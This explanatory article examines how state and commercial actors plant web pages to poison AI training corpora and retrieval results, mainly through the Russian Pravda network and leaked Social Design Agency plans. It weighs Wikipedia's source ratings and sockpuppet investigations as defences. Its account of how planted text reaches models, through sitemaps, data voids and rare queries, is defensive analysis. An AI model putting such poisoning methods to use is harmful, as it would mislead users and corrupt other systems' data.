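# Using Wikipedia-style source ratings to protect AI training and retrieval data

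## How web text reaches AI models and why people plant it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, draw on text that other people have published to answer questions about the world. Much of that text comes from the open web, where anyone can add more. Governments and companies therefore have a reason to publish pages aimed at the models rather than at human readers. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have long dealt with a similar problem. They have to decide which publishers an encyclopedia should believe and which editor accounts belong to the same person. Many of their judgments are public and free to use, so AI developers could borrow them or copy the methods behind them.

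### Training and retrieval

A web page can affect a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. In training, a developer runs an enormous body of text, the training corpus, through the model, which predicts each fragment from the ones before it. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. Each page leaves a small change spread across the weights rather than a copy stored in one place. Passages that recur in the corpus leave a stronger trace, and the model can sometimes complete them word for word.

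Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It releases a new crawl about once a month, each with roughly two billion pages, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Models built outside the leading companies depend on it most. Whether a page's text gets into the archive depends partly on how the site is built. The English-language site of a Russian propaganda network called Pravda has a sitemap, a directory that leads crawling software to its articles. DFRLab found about 40,000 of the site's pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. By contrast, most pages from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations sites, load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's software does not run, so the archive holds those pages without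 their text.

Text in the archive may also never reach a model, because developers remove duplicates, score pages for quality and discard much of the text before training. Even if a single crawl held all 40,000 Pravda pages, they would make up one page in 50,000. DFRLab nevertheless expects them to skew answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. This is a forecast, because the model it tested, Meta's Llama 3.1, learned from text collected up to December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed.

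Retrieval happens after training, when someone asks a question. The chatbot's software sends a query to a search engine, fetches some of the results and adds passages from them to the model's input, next to the question. The model writes its answer from that input, often with links, and its weights don't change. A new web page can therefore affect answers the same day it is published, but it can affect the weights only when a developer next trains a model.

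Planted pages have the best chance of reaching an AI model in a data void, a subject on which few credible pages exist. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) describes how, when no mainstream outlet has covered a topic, a search returns whichever sites have, including sites built to fill the gap.

Training and retrieval differ most in what a developer can do once someone notices a bad site. In retrieval, the developer can block the domain, and the next search will skip it, although the owner may move to a new domain or other sites may carry the same text. In training, the developer can remove the site from the next corpus, but the current model's weights already reflect it, mixed in with everything else. DFRLab writes that the only fix is to retrain the whole model, at great expense. This may be too strong, since developers routinely give a finished model further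 training to change how it answers. But DFRLab warns in the same study that such adjustments obscure a model's raw behaviour, which is different from removing what it learned.

Data poisoning means placing text where a model will train on it or retrieve it, in order to change what the model says. A narrower term, "LLM grooming", means flooding the web with text so that it enters training data. It comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American nonprofit American Sunlight Project. The British think tank Demos uses "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, for putting false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Press coverage often conflates the two. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence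 Tools*, a report for the ratings company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) wrote that Pravda was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's article on their findings, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, described the problem as one of training data, which a blocklist applied when a user asks a question would not fix.

### Wikipedia as text and as judge

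Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia with editions in more than 300 languages. Its articles are easy to copy, cover almost every subject and rank high in most searches, so they reach AI models through both training and retrieval. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* therefore examines what happens to models when Wikipedia articles cite propaganda sites.

Wikipedia is also a community whose members spend much of their time judging other people's text. Its rules require articles to rely on published sources, so editors argue about which sources to trust. On English Wikipedia, they record the outcomes for the most disputed sources in a public table.

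Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, without credentials or pay. Britta Gustafson, who started editing in the site's first year, called it "basically a fun and oddly serious hobby" in Techdirt in July 2026. Administrators are volunteer editors with extra tools, which other editors grant them, usually after a public discussion or a vote. They can delete pages, lock them against changes and block accounts, but their role gives them no special say over what an article states. Each language edition chooses its own administrators and writes most of its own rules, so English Wikipedia's decision about a newspaper does not bind German Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the servers, raises money and provides technical and legal support, but largely leaves the articles to the editors.

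### The Pravda network

The best-documented case of mass-produced text that may be aimed at machines is the Pravda network, named after the Russian word for truth. It was first exposed in *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online. The agency counted 193 sites on shared infrastructure. The oldest, from 2013 onwards, carried news for Russian and Ukrainian localities. Another 41 appeared in 2022 for Russian speakers in Ukraine, and in June 2023 five "pravda" sites began publishing for France, Poland, Spain, and German- and English-speaking countries. The operators use software to copy all their content from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and to translate it automatically. One article translated the name of the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, as "The Column". The five newest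 sites published 152,464 articles in under three months.

By April 2026 the network had grown to more than 150 sites in over eighty languages, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). Totals depend on what is counted. The American Sunlight Project found 97 distinct sites behind 182 web addresses, many of which redirect to one another. Myth Detector's *Pravda Network* puts the total at 5,089,708 articles by 8 August 2025. The often-repeated figure of 3.6 million articles a year is a rough estimate, which the American Sunlight Project extrapolated from two days of output at ten of the sites. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in that sample, and the sample left out a site aimed at the United States that published 3,474 articles in two days. The group thinks its estimate is too low.

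The evidence about who runs the network is good but incomplete. Archived copies of the older sites show the logo of TigerWeb, a web-development company in Simferopol in Russian-occupied Crimea, beside the Russian words for "development and technical support". Some also show an email address belonging to its founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko. VIGINUM, which published these findings in a second part of its report, suspected that TigerWeb was working for a client but could not identify the client. The European Union sanctioned the company and Shevchenko in July 2025. The entry on Shevchenko in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2025) describes TigerWeb as the company that "runs" the network and links his work to Russian government policy, but does not name a client.

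Few people visit the sites. According to VIGINUM, the five pravda sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, or roughly three visits for every new article if they were still publishing at their summer rate. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The American Sunlight Project examined 67 Telegram channels and found a median of eight subscribers. By comparison, the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, gets more than 14.4 million visits a month, according to NewsGuard figures reported by DW.

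The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch that the intended audience is mostly software, especially crawlers that gather training text. The sites have no search box, pictures overlap the text, and scrolling sometimes fails. Russian propagandists can evidently build working websites when they want human readers, as they have at RT. The group adds that the network started in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, but the timing is weak evidence. The pravda sites were a new branch of an operation that had been registering near-identical news portals since 2013, and its managers may have reused the design.

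There are other explanations that don't require a chatbot, and the American Sunlight Project gives two. The operators may want to saturate the web so that other writers pick the material up. In December 2023, for example, a user added two pravda articles as sources to a French Wikipedia page on a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the page appeared. Or the operators may be relying on people's tendency to believe a claim more readily when they meet it repeatedly, from what look like separate sources. DFRLab describes another, which is to carry stories from banned Russian outlets past European sanctions.

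The inference is therefore plausible but unproved, though whether it is true may not matter much to a developer. When VIGINUM tested Google, the French site did not rank among the first results for a general query such as "France Ukraine", but it came top for the odd phrase "leader palestine syndicate". Pages that appear for rare queries will appear in a chatbot's searches as well as a person's, whatever their makers intended.

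### The Social Design Agency files

Clearer evidence of intent emerged in June 2026 from a different contractor, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), published by Bloomberg, described 73 files leaked from the firm. Hackers appear to have caused the leak, according to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia*. European officials and researchers told the Bloomberg reporters they believed the files were genuine, and the reporters confirmed from domain records that the 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed.

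The planners wanted to use Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to shape how people and chatbots understand political issues. One proposal, dated 14 April 2026, less than eight weeks before an election in Armenia, was for an Armenian clone of Wikipedia. Staff would optimize the clone for search engines, track which pages drew the most readers and add their own passages to those pages, including some accusing a leading politician of invented crimes. The planners meant to host the site in Turkey to hide its origin, and forecast 5,000 visitors a day within three months. For Germany, a planning document from January listed 200,000 web pages as already created and set a monthly target of "training" six AI platforms on edited articles.

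Baker and Bengani found three sites, registered in January, with Russian-language pages on Armenia copied from Wikipedia. One page on the Armenian diaspora no longer mentioned the end of the Soviet Union. The sites' internet provider suspended all three on 9 June.

The files are evidence of what the agency wanted to do, or at least of what it thought its client would pay for, since a contractor's targets are partly sales material. Baker and Bengani report no case of a chatbot whose answers changed as a result. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told them he doubted that a copy of Wikipedia could succeed without many editors to keep it current. His doubt is reasonable for a site that needs loyal readers, but a clone that only has to appear in a chatbot's search results for a few weeks before a vote may not need to last.

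Russia is not alone in this. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports on an Israeli-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays so that chatbots will pick them up. The motive can also be commercial. *Companies are getting AI chatbots to smear their competitors* (Stokel-Walker) describes firms that try to get chatbots to disparage their rivals. Researchers disagree about how well any of this works. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) found leading chatbots much less likely to repeat Kremlin propaganda than earlier audits had suggested. But *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) found that AI assistants cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of their Russian-language answers about Latvia's election.

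No developer can check billions of pages one by one for truth. Rating a publisher once and applying that rating to everything it publishes takes far less work, and Wikipedia's editors do roughly this by hand when they rate a source. Can such ratings keep planted text out of training corpora and search results, or at least reduce its weight there?

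## How Wikipedia editors rate sources

English Wikipedia's source ratings come from arguments over particular citations. Editors don't try to rate the whole web, and most arguments end without a rating. Editors rate a publisher only when they keep disagreeing about it or when someone asks the community for a formal decision.

### From a disputed citation to a listed rating

Suppose an editor adds a sentence to an article and cites a tabloid. A second editor distrusts the tabloid and reverts the edit, restoring the previous version. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the two should not keep undoing each other's work. They should open a discussion on the article's talk page and argue from policy, sources and common sense. If they disagree about whether anyone should cite the tabloid, either of them can take the question to the reliable sources noticeboard, a public page where editors from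 across the site discuss publishers. They can first search its archives to see whether other editors have already discussed this.

A noticeboard discussion can stay informal, with a few editors giving their opinions. An editor who wants a decision that others will treat as settled opens a request for comment, a formal discussion that anyone can join. Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, *Archive 353* (2021), includes a typical example. On 4 September 2021, the editor David Gerard asked about NewsBlaze, a news site that Wikipedia articles then cited 348 times. He offered the usual four options: generally reliable; no consensus, or additional considerations apply; generally unreliable; or not reliable at all and should be deprecated. Editors deprecated NewsBlaze on 16 September, according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page.

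Someone then closes the discussion by summarizing the consensus. Editors call their contributions "!votes" (the exclamation mark means "not") because the closer is supposed to weigh the arguments, not just count votes. Other editors should treat the closing as authoritative unless it is clearly out of date, and only a newer request for comment can overturn it.

The last step is an entry on Wikipedia's perennial sources list, which editors started in 2018. The rules for entries are on the list's own page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. A source qualifies after one uninterrupted request for comment on the noticeboard, or after two significant discussions. A discussion needs only two participants to count as significant if it is on the noticeboard and has the source's name in its heading, and three otherwise. One entry can therefore rest on much more discussion than another with the same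 rating, but each links to its discussions so that readers can check. Any editor can write or correct an entry, provided it only summarises what others have already said. Entries are marked as stale if nobody has discussed them on the noticeboard for four calendar years, although editors should normally assume that the old rating still holds.

A site's quality can't be inferred from its absence from the list. The site may be obscure, or so clearly reliable or unreliable that editors never debated it. Editors are also supposed to propose deprecation mainly for sources that people often cite or discuss, so a new propaganda site that no Wikipedia editor has tried to use will probably not be on the list.

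The procedure can also go wrong. In 2019 editors agreed overwhelmingly to deprecate a batch of sites associated with Russian disinformation in Ukraine, and the television channel 112 Ukraine was deprecated and blacklisted along with them. In 2020 someone pointed out that nobody had discussed the channel by name before the request to blacklist it. Editors then reached a rough consensus that it was unreliable, but not that they should deprecate or blacklist it, and its blacklisting was reversed.

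### The five ratings and the software behind them

The list has five ratings. Each is guidance for editors on how to use a source, which is slightly different from an estimate of how often the source is right.

| Rating | What it means | What an editor may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors agree that the source is reliable in most cases within its areas of expertise, and it has a reputation for checking facts and correcting errors | Cite it, after judging how much weight it deserves | BBC, Agence France-Presse |
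| No consensus, unclear, or additional considerations apply | Editors disagree, or agree that reliability depends on the circumstances | Decide case by case | BuzzFeed, China Daily |
| Generally unreliable | Editors agree that the source is questionable in most cases, for example because it has no editorial team or publishes users' own material | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person; uncontroversial statements about itself and self-published work by established experts are exceptions | Bild, Blogger |
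| Deprecated | A request for comment ended in agreement to prohibit the source in general | Use it for uncontroversial statements about itself and in a few other rare cases | Daily Mail, China Global Television Network |
| Blacklisted | People have persistently abused links to the site, usually by spamming them | Add no link without a specific exemption | Breitbart News, Change.org |

These ratings do not form a single scale from true to false. The middle rating covers both sources that editors disagree about and sources that they agree are good only for some purposes. According to the companion page *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Further classification*, these share a rating because editors should approach both with extra care. "Generally unreliable" includes the preprint server arXiv, because researchers post papers there without peer review, although editors may still cite a preprint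 by an established expert. Blacklisting is mostly a response to spam. Change.org is on the blacklist because editors worried that people would use Wikipedia to collect signatures for petitions. A site can also have two ratings, as Breitbart does.

The list doesn't block sources itself, so editors have to set up separate software for that. For a deprecated source, they typically use two tools. A program called XLinkBot automatically reverts links added by unregistered users and by accounts less than seven days old. For older accounts, edit filter 869 checks each edit before the site saves it and displays a warning about the existing consensus if the edit cites a deprecated source. The editor can still save the edit, but the filter tags it so others can find it.

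The blacklist is stricter. An editor who tries to save an edit with a link to a blacklisted site sees an error message and cannot save the edit unless that particular link is on a separate whitelist. English Wikipedia has its own blacklist, and another covers all the Wikimedia Foundation's projects. Not every deprecated source has a filter. Editors could not agree on one for the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, and they decided against one for the company database Crunchbase so that articles could still link to it outside their references.

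### The Daily Mail decision

The first source editors deprecated was the Daily Mail, a British tabloid whose website is among the most widely read news sites in the world. They had been debating its reliability since at least early 2015, a Wikimedia Foundation spokeswoman told Press Gazette. In January 2017 an editor opened a request for comment about it.

Supporters gave examples of what the editors who closed the discussion called "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* reproduces the closers' answers to the opponents' three main objections. Some opponents said that the Mail was reliable on certain subjects. The closers accepted the supporters' reply that better sources should exist on those subjects too. Others said that the paper may have been more reliable in the past, and that an article about the Mail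 itself might need to cite it. The closers thought these were good points that would rarely matter, and left them to editors' common sense. Opponents also complained that singling out one newspaper did nothing about other poor sources. The closers ruled this outside the scope of the discussion but allowed for later discussions.

The reply about better sources suits an encyclopedia, which needs only one good source for each fact, but it doesn't help with a story that only the Mail has covered. Slate's *Wikipedia’s Daily Mail Ban Is a Welcome Rebuke to Terrible Journalism* (2017) pointed out that such stories exist, and editors can still allow citations to them case by case.

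The editors who closed the discussion on 8 February found the Mail "generally unreliable" and said its use should be "generally prohibited, especially when other more reliable sources exist". Editors could no longer cite it to show that a subject was notable enough for its own article. The closers also recommended an edit filter and, in a passage that Nieman Lab quoted, asked volunteers to review the thousands of existing citations.

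Newspapers called this a ban. TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth (2017) reported in the Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, that some editors objected to the word. Many editors had already avoided the Mail for years. In an editorial quoted by Press Gazette, The Times suspected the editors of disliking the Mail's opinions. Slate approved of the decision overall but worried that the people making it were not necessarily media experts, and that an all-or-nothing ban doesn't allow for degrees of credibility.

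Editors have returned to the decision several times. They added the Mail to XLinkBot's list in 2018. They challenged the decision in a second request for comment in 2019, which upheld it, and held a third in 2020. In November 2020 they deprecated the paper's sister title, the Mail on Sunday, after a separate discussion. The 2017 closing doesn't contain the word "deprecate", and editors were still arguing about what the closing meant in a thread on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Archive 280*). Its wording nevertheless became the model for later proposals. On 25 September 2018 editors deprecated two American political sites, the right-wing Breitbart and the left-wing Occupy Democrats.

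Editors sometimes change a source's rating after a later review. They deprecated CounterPunch, a left-wing American magazine, in October 2021. A year later, in a new request for comment, they reached no consensus for deprecation, and the magazine is now rated "generally unreliable".

### Ratings that change with the subject, date and use

Many entries give a website more than one rating. The second part of the perennial sources list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/2*, gives the technology site CNET three. Editors consider its technology articles generally reliable up to October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought the site. They have no consensus on the next two years, because executives pressed writers to favour advertisers. They rate CNET generally unreliable from November 2022, partly because it began using an AI tool to produce finance articles full of errors. Editors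 also note that another company bought CNET in August 2024, so the reasons for the low rating may no longer apply. Anyone using these ratings needs to know a CNET article's publication date.

A source's rating can also depend on the topic. Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news agency, has separate entries for general topics, where editors have reached no consensus, and for controversial topics and international politics, where they consider it generally unreliable. The insurance broker Aon is generally reliable on the weather, because it publishes damage estimates that are hard to find elsewhere. Ratings can also differ between kinds of text from the same publisher. Bloomberg's news is generally reliable, but its profiles of companies and executives draw on press releases, and editors should use them only for uncontroversial facts. A site can also be rated differently from its owner. Check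 Your Fact, a fact-checking site, is generally reliable, while the Daily Caller, which owns it, is deprecated.

Editors also treat facts and opinions differently. They should never cite Breitbart for facts, but they may cite it for its writers' opinions if the sentence in the article attributes those opinions to them. They may cite China Daily, which the Chinese Communist Party owns, for the party's position and, cautiously, for non-political events in mainland China.

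The China Daily entry also shows that ratings depend on what else is available. In 2021 editors narrowly decided against deprecating the paper because there were so few usable sources on Chinese topics. In the Daily Mail case, by contrast, editors argued that the paper was easy to replace. A rating therefore combines a judgment about a source's accuracy with one about how badly an encyclopedia needs it. In a data void, where every available source is poor, concerns about accuracy can favor rejecting a source while the need for it favors keeping it.

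Whether a source is suitable depends on the claim as well as the source's rating, so the list does not approve or ban sources outright. A generally reliable newspaper may be the wrong source for an extraordinary claim, for medicine or for a subject outside its expertise, while a deprecated source may be suitable for its own history. Editors are supposed to review each citation to a deprecated source before removing it, which takes time and explains why some remain.

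### Do editors follow the ratings?

The best evidence on whether the list changes what editors cite is *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023), a study by researchers at two South Korean institutes and the Wikimedia Foundation. Of the 356 web domains on the list in September 2021, the researchers called the 54 worst-rated "risky" (36 deprecated and 18 blacklisted). Before the list existed, 0.95% of English Wikipedia's articles cited at least one of these 54 domains. By March 2022, the figure was 0.17%, in a dataset of about 6.5 million pages.

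They also measured how long risky references lasted by recording when editors added and removed each one. They compared the year before a domain was classified as deprecated or blacklisted with the year after. The median lifespan fell by more than a factor of three, and the values marked on their graph suggest it went from 146 days to 45. The 75th percentile appears to have fallen less, from 248 days to 176.

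This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the list. Baigutanova and colleagues also tracked "reference risk", the share of an article's citations that are risky. In a random sample of 20,000 articles, average risk started to fall in 2018, the year the list appeared. In the 10,000 most-viewed articles, it started to fall in 2016, so something other than the list must have started that decline, perhaps the same growing impatience with poor sources that led to the Daily Mail decision. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes deprecation as writing down a status that the source already had. Editors who argue for weeks about a website are likely to start deleting links to it even if nobody adds it to the list.

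Classification often comes with a filter, a bot or a block, and the study does not separate the effect of these tools from that of the rating, which makes the cause even harder to identify. A reference's lifespan runs from its addition to its removal, so the lifespan figures may exclude references that nobody has removed. The main lifespan analysis also leaves out the Daily Mail and The Sun, another British tabloid, because editors had discussed their status repeatedly. References to those two papers tended to survive for a long time, so the main result omits some of the hardest cases.

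One comparison does suggest that the list made a difference. The researchers also tracked 791 false or misleading news sites from a separate list by the communications scholar Melissa Zimdars. The share of Wikipedia articles citing any of them stayed at 0.65% throughout. If editors had become stricter about bad websites in general, that figure should have fallen too. This is only a rough check, because Zimdars's sites were not chosen to resemble the 54 risky ones. The ratings, together with the arguments and software around them, probably speed up the removal of sources that editors had already come to distrust.

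The study also found that new editors who had worked on the same article on the same day as an experienced editor later added fewer risky references than comparable newcomers who had not, at least in the random sample. A table of ratings copied from Wikipedia would not include what editors learn this way. All these measurements concern compliance with the list rather than accuracy. The researchers did not check whether a cited page supported the sentence it was attached to.

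### Wikipedia compared with Grokipedia

Elon Musk's encyclopedia Grokipedia, written by his company's AI model Grok, doesn't have to follow the perennial sources list. Musk launched it on 27 October 2025, and over the next three days Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 of its articles, nearly all of them. *What did Elon change?* compares these with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles and sorts the citations in both using the list, which by then rated 880 domains.

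On Wikipedia, 12.7% of citations went to generally reliable sources, 2.9% to generally unreliable ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. On Grokipedia, the shares were 7.7%, 5.4% and 0.1%. At least one blacklisted source was cited in 0.6% of the Wikipedia articles and 5.5% of the Grokipedia articles. Part of this ninefold gap arises because Grokipedia's articles have about twice as many citations, and so more chances to include a blacklisted source. The gap was wider among articles that Grokipedia had not marked as adapted from Wikipedia, at 0.9% for Wikipedia and 11.7% for Grokipedia.

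Using Wikipedia's ratings to compare it with Grokipedia is somewhat circular, because Wikipedia's editors wrote the ratings and its software blocks blacklisted links. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings of news sites, and again found that Grokipedia cited unreliable sites at a higher rate. Sites in the lowest fifth of the scale made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while the matching Wikipedia articles cited neither.

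The difference in reliable citations is harder to interpret. Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains include more academic sources than Wikipedia's (19 against two) and fewer mainstream news outlets. Editors seldom argue about academic journals, so few journals have a rating, and citing a journal instead of a newspaper can lower the "generally reliable" share without making an article worse. Grokipedia also cites more social media, which editors rate as generally unreliable because users publish there without editorial review. Some of its 5.4% is therefore probably posts and videos, not propaganda.

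The ratings also don't keep every unreliable source out of Wikipedia. In the comparison, 21.8% of its articles cited at least one generally unreliable source. Some of these citations will be legitimate exceptions, such as a company's account of itself, and others will be ones that nobody has reviewed yet. Most citations in both encyclopedias went to domains with no rating, so a developer could not use Wikipedia's list to judge them.

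## How Wikipedia editors find coordinated accounts, and what they have caught

A source rating assesses a publisher, so it can't stop an editor who quotes respectable newspapers selectively or opens six accounts to win a discussion about a newspaper's rating. Wikipedia's editors look into suspected use of multiple accounts through sockpuppet investigations. A sockpuppet is one of several accounts that the same person runs to deceive others, and editors call that person the sockmaster.

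Under Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy, an editor may keep a second account for use on public computers, for running a bot or for writing about a subject that could cause trouble with family or colleagues. Editors may not use second accounts to fake support in a discussion, get around a block or split up their editing history to hide a pattern. They also may not create a "strawman" account to argue the opposing side so badly that it loses.

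### From a suspicion to a block

An investigation starts when an editor notices that two accounts behave alike. The editor files a report on a public page, under the name of the oldest account in the suspected group. The report must include evidence, which should be in the form of diffs (links showing exactly what an edit changed), according to Wikipedia's sockpuppet investigations page. Private emails and logs may not go on the page. Reporters usually don't notify the accused, following the advice on Wikipedia's page on dealing with sockpuppets. They should also keep the explanation very short. In *How to file a good SPI*, a volunteer's guide to writing these reports, Blablubbs advises, "Assume that clerks and admins are lazy".

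The evidence at this stage is behavioural. *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia* (Solorio, Hasan and Mizan, 2013) lists what reporters typically cite: the articles and topics the accounts share, when they were created, when they edit, how they vandalise pages and how they vote in disagreements. Writing habits also count, such as leaving out the space after a full stop, which was noticeable in one case the paper reprints. Any one of these similarities is weak evidence alone, since thousands of people edit the article on a popular film. The case is stronger when unusual similarities coincide, for example when two accounts take an interest in the same obscure company, make the same odd error and join a discussion within minutes of each other.

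An administrator then reads the report and can reject it, block the accounts or ask for a CheckUser search. CheckUser is a restricted tool for comparing accounts' technical data, and the trusted editors who can use it are also called CheckUsers. According to Wikipedia's *Guide to filing cases*, reporters should not request a search for obvious, disruptive sockpuppets, because administrators can block those on behaviour alone. Searches are for complex cases, where the behaviour suggests a link but doesn't justify a block. The reporter has to explain why the behaviour isn't enough for a block, and a clerk, one of the editors who manage the case pages, endorses or declines the request. If the suspect is an administrator, the case goes to the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected editors that handles the most serious disputes.

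CheckUsers also need good cause specific to the account they search. The policy prohibits "fishing", or looking through the logs in the hope of finding something. This protects editors' privacy, but it means that someone must already suspect an account before CheckUsers may use the technical data to look for a network.

### What the technical data can show

A CheckUser looks in the server log to see an account's IP addresses, which are the numbers that identify its internet connections. The log also holds some information about the browser and device. If two accounts with the same habits use the same connection and the same unusual device, the case against them is strong.

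A shared address can also have an innocent explanation. Two people in one household, office or university may edit through the same connection, and the policy advises them to declare this on their user pages. Conversely, someone who runs one account from a phone and another through a paid proxy may leave no match. The tool shows whether a technical link exists at the time of the search. It cannot prove an editor's innocence, and CheckUsers refuse requests from editors who want a check for that purpose. Blablubbs writes that CheckUsers can sometimes recover data for accounts that have been idle for months or even years, but the odds fall with time. A reporter who accuses a long-dormant account therefore needs a case that does not depend on technical evidence.

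Wikipedia once showed everyone the IP addresses of people who edited without registering. It now gives each of these people a temporary account and hides the address from most editors. According to Wikipedia's page on temporary account IP viewers, 1,155 people could see the addresses in December 2025, of whom 330 held a special permission and the rest were administrators. Applicants for the permission need a six-month-old account and at least 300 edits, and the software logs each time a permission holder views an address.

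The investigators post their finding in public, but CheckUsers won't publicly connect an account with an IP address. Administrators block the sockpuppets indefinitely and decide case by case what to do about the main account. A block only stops one account from editing. If CheckUsers catch someone using sockpuppets at least twice more after an indefinite block, that person counts as banned from the site, and the ban applies to any account they use.

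Solorio and colleagues say that most reports are confirmed, because editors file them only after seeing something suspicious. The cases they collected, mostly from 2009 and 2010, include 305 confirmed reports and 105 with a negative verdict. Accusations are wrong or unproven often enough that a developer should not treat a report as proof.

### Paid editors and recruited supporters

Many of the large cases involve paid editing, which differs from sockpuppetry because a paid editor may have only one account. The Wikimedia Foundation has required paid editors to disclose their employer or client since 2014. It added this rule to its terms of use after a 2013 investigation of Wiki-PR, a Texas consulting firm, led to blocks or bans on more than 250 accounts. Firms that don't want to disclose their clients have a reason to use sockpuppets, because a single account that praises dozens of unrelated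 companies soon attracts attention.

Real people who coordinate outside Wikipedia are the hardest to catch. Each has their own way of writing and uses their own computer and connection, so a CheckUser search finds nothing to link them. Their behaviour is also ambiguous, because people who share an opinion often edit the same articles and vote the same way without coordinating. Editors call it "canvassing" when someone recruits selected people to sway a discussion, and "meatpuppetry" when the recruits open accounts for that purpose.

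Wikipedia editors don't always have to prove that accounts are coordinated before acting on their suspicions. A 2005 Arbitration Committee decision lets them treat several accounts as one user when settling a dispute if they can't tell whether the accounts are one person's sockpuppets or belong to several people with similar habits. Editors can also give little weight to new accounts that all express the same view. Both rules work well against a sudden crowd of newcomers, but less well against coordinated editors with long and varied histories, who look like any other group of colleagues who agree.

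Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) describes such a case. The seven were experienced editors, including a founding member of a mainland Chinese user group, and the allegations included canvassing in elections. Some of the evidence came from a chat group, where one member had suggested reporting Hong Kong editors to the national security police. An accuser needs private messages like these to prove coordination, but nobody may post them on the public investigations page. The Wikimedia Foundation imposed the bans, a measure it had taken against only 93 users since 2012.

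### Orangemoody

Orangemoody, the biggest paid-editing case of its time on English Wikipedia, began with complaints from people who had been asked for money. Editors named the case after the first account they identified, and on 31 August 2015 they announced that they had blocked 381 accounts. The Signpost's *Massive paid editing network unearthed on the English Wikipedia* (2015) explains how the scheme worked.

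Newcomers can submit draft articles, and volunteers decline those that read like advertising or whose subject is too obscure. The ring searched the declined drafts for businesses and people who might pay. Some accounts improved the drafts, while others made trivial edits until the software granted them the right to publish. Somebody contacted the subject, posed as an experienced editor and offered to publish the article for a fee. After payment, one account published it and another marked it as reviewed so that the volunteers who check new pages would skip it.

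Later the ring contacted the client again, and the "editor" offered to protect the article from vandalism and deletion for a monthly fee, which was $30 in the confirmed examples. In several cases other accounts in the ring had successfully requested the deletion of groups of articles, and investigators suspected they did this to frighten clients into paying. The editors who led the investigation thought some of these tactics might amount to extortion, according to *Wikipedia blocks accounts linked to paid edits* (2015).

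The complaints reached Wikipedia separately, through anonymous comments in deletion discussions, emails to its volunteer help desk and messages to individual administrators. The investigation started in early July, according to Splinter's *Wikipedia editors just banned 381 accounts*. Slate's *Wikipedia bans 318 accounts for doing clandestine brand promotion* (2015) reports that CheckUsers found evidence of activity between April and August but suspected that the ring was older. The 318 in Slate's headline seems to be 381 with two digits swapped.

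The ring's size made it harder to investigate. Risker, one of the editors involved, told The Signpost that CheckUser tools usually work well but are inefficient for large numbers of accounts that each use several IP addresses. She was unsure how closely the accounts were connected until a Foundation employee drew them as a network. Editors then blocked all the accounts at once, using a bot built for the job, and deleted almost all the articles the ring had created. The list of deletions ran to 254 pages. Editors were less selective than usual partly because they wanted to stop the ring from demanding more money from the articles' subjects.

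Nobody caught the operator, and because blocks apply to accounts and addresses, the person or group behind them could return with new ones. The ring was exposed because it demanded more money from people who had already paid. The Signpost pointed out that the announcement mentioned no client who had reported the arrangement unprompted, and suggested that the ring might still have been operating if it had been less greedy.

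### Agencies that make smaller changes

Later cases suggest that professional firms have learned to avoid edits that other editors will notice. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020) described an investigation of paid-editing agencies that two French Wikipedia editors, Jules* and 0x010C, published in May 2020. One agency told them it couldn't remove well-sourced criticism because "moderators" would restore it, but offered to bury the criticism in new positive material. Administrators blocked about 200 accounts, some of which had also edited English Wikipedia. A public-relations executive whose accounts were among those blocked told Le Monde that his firm only trained companies.

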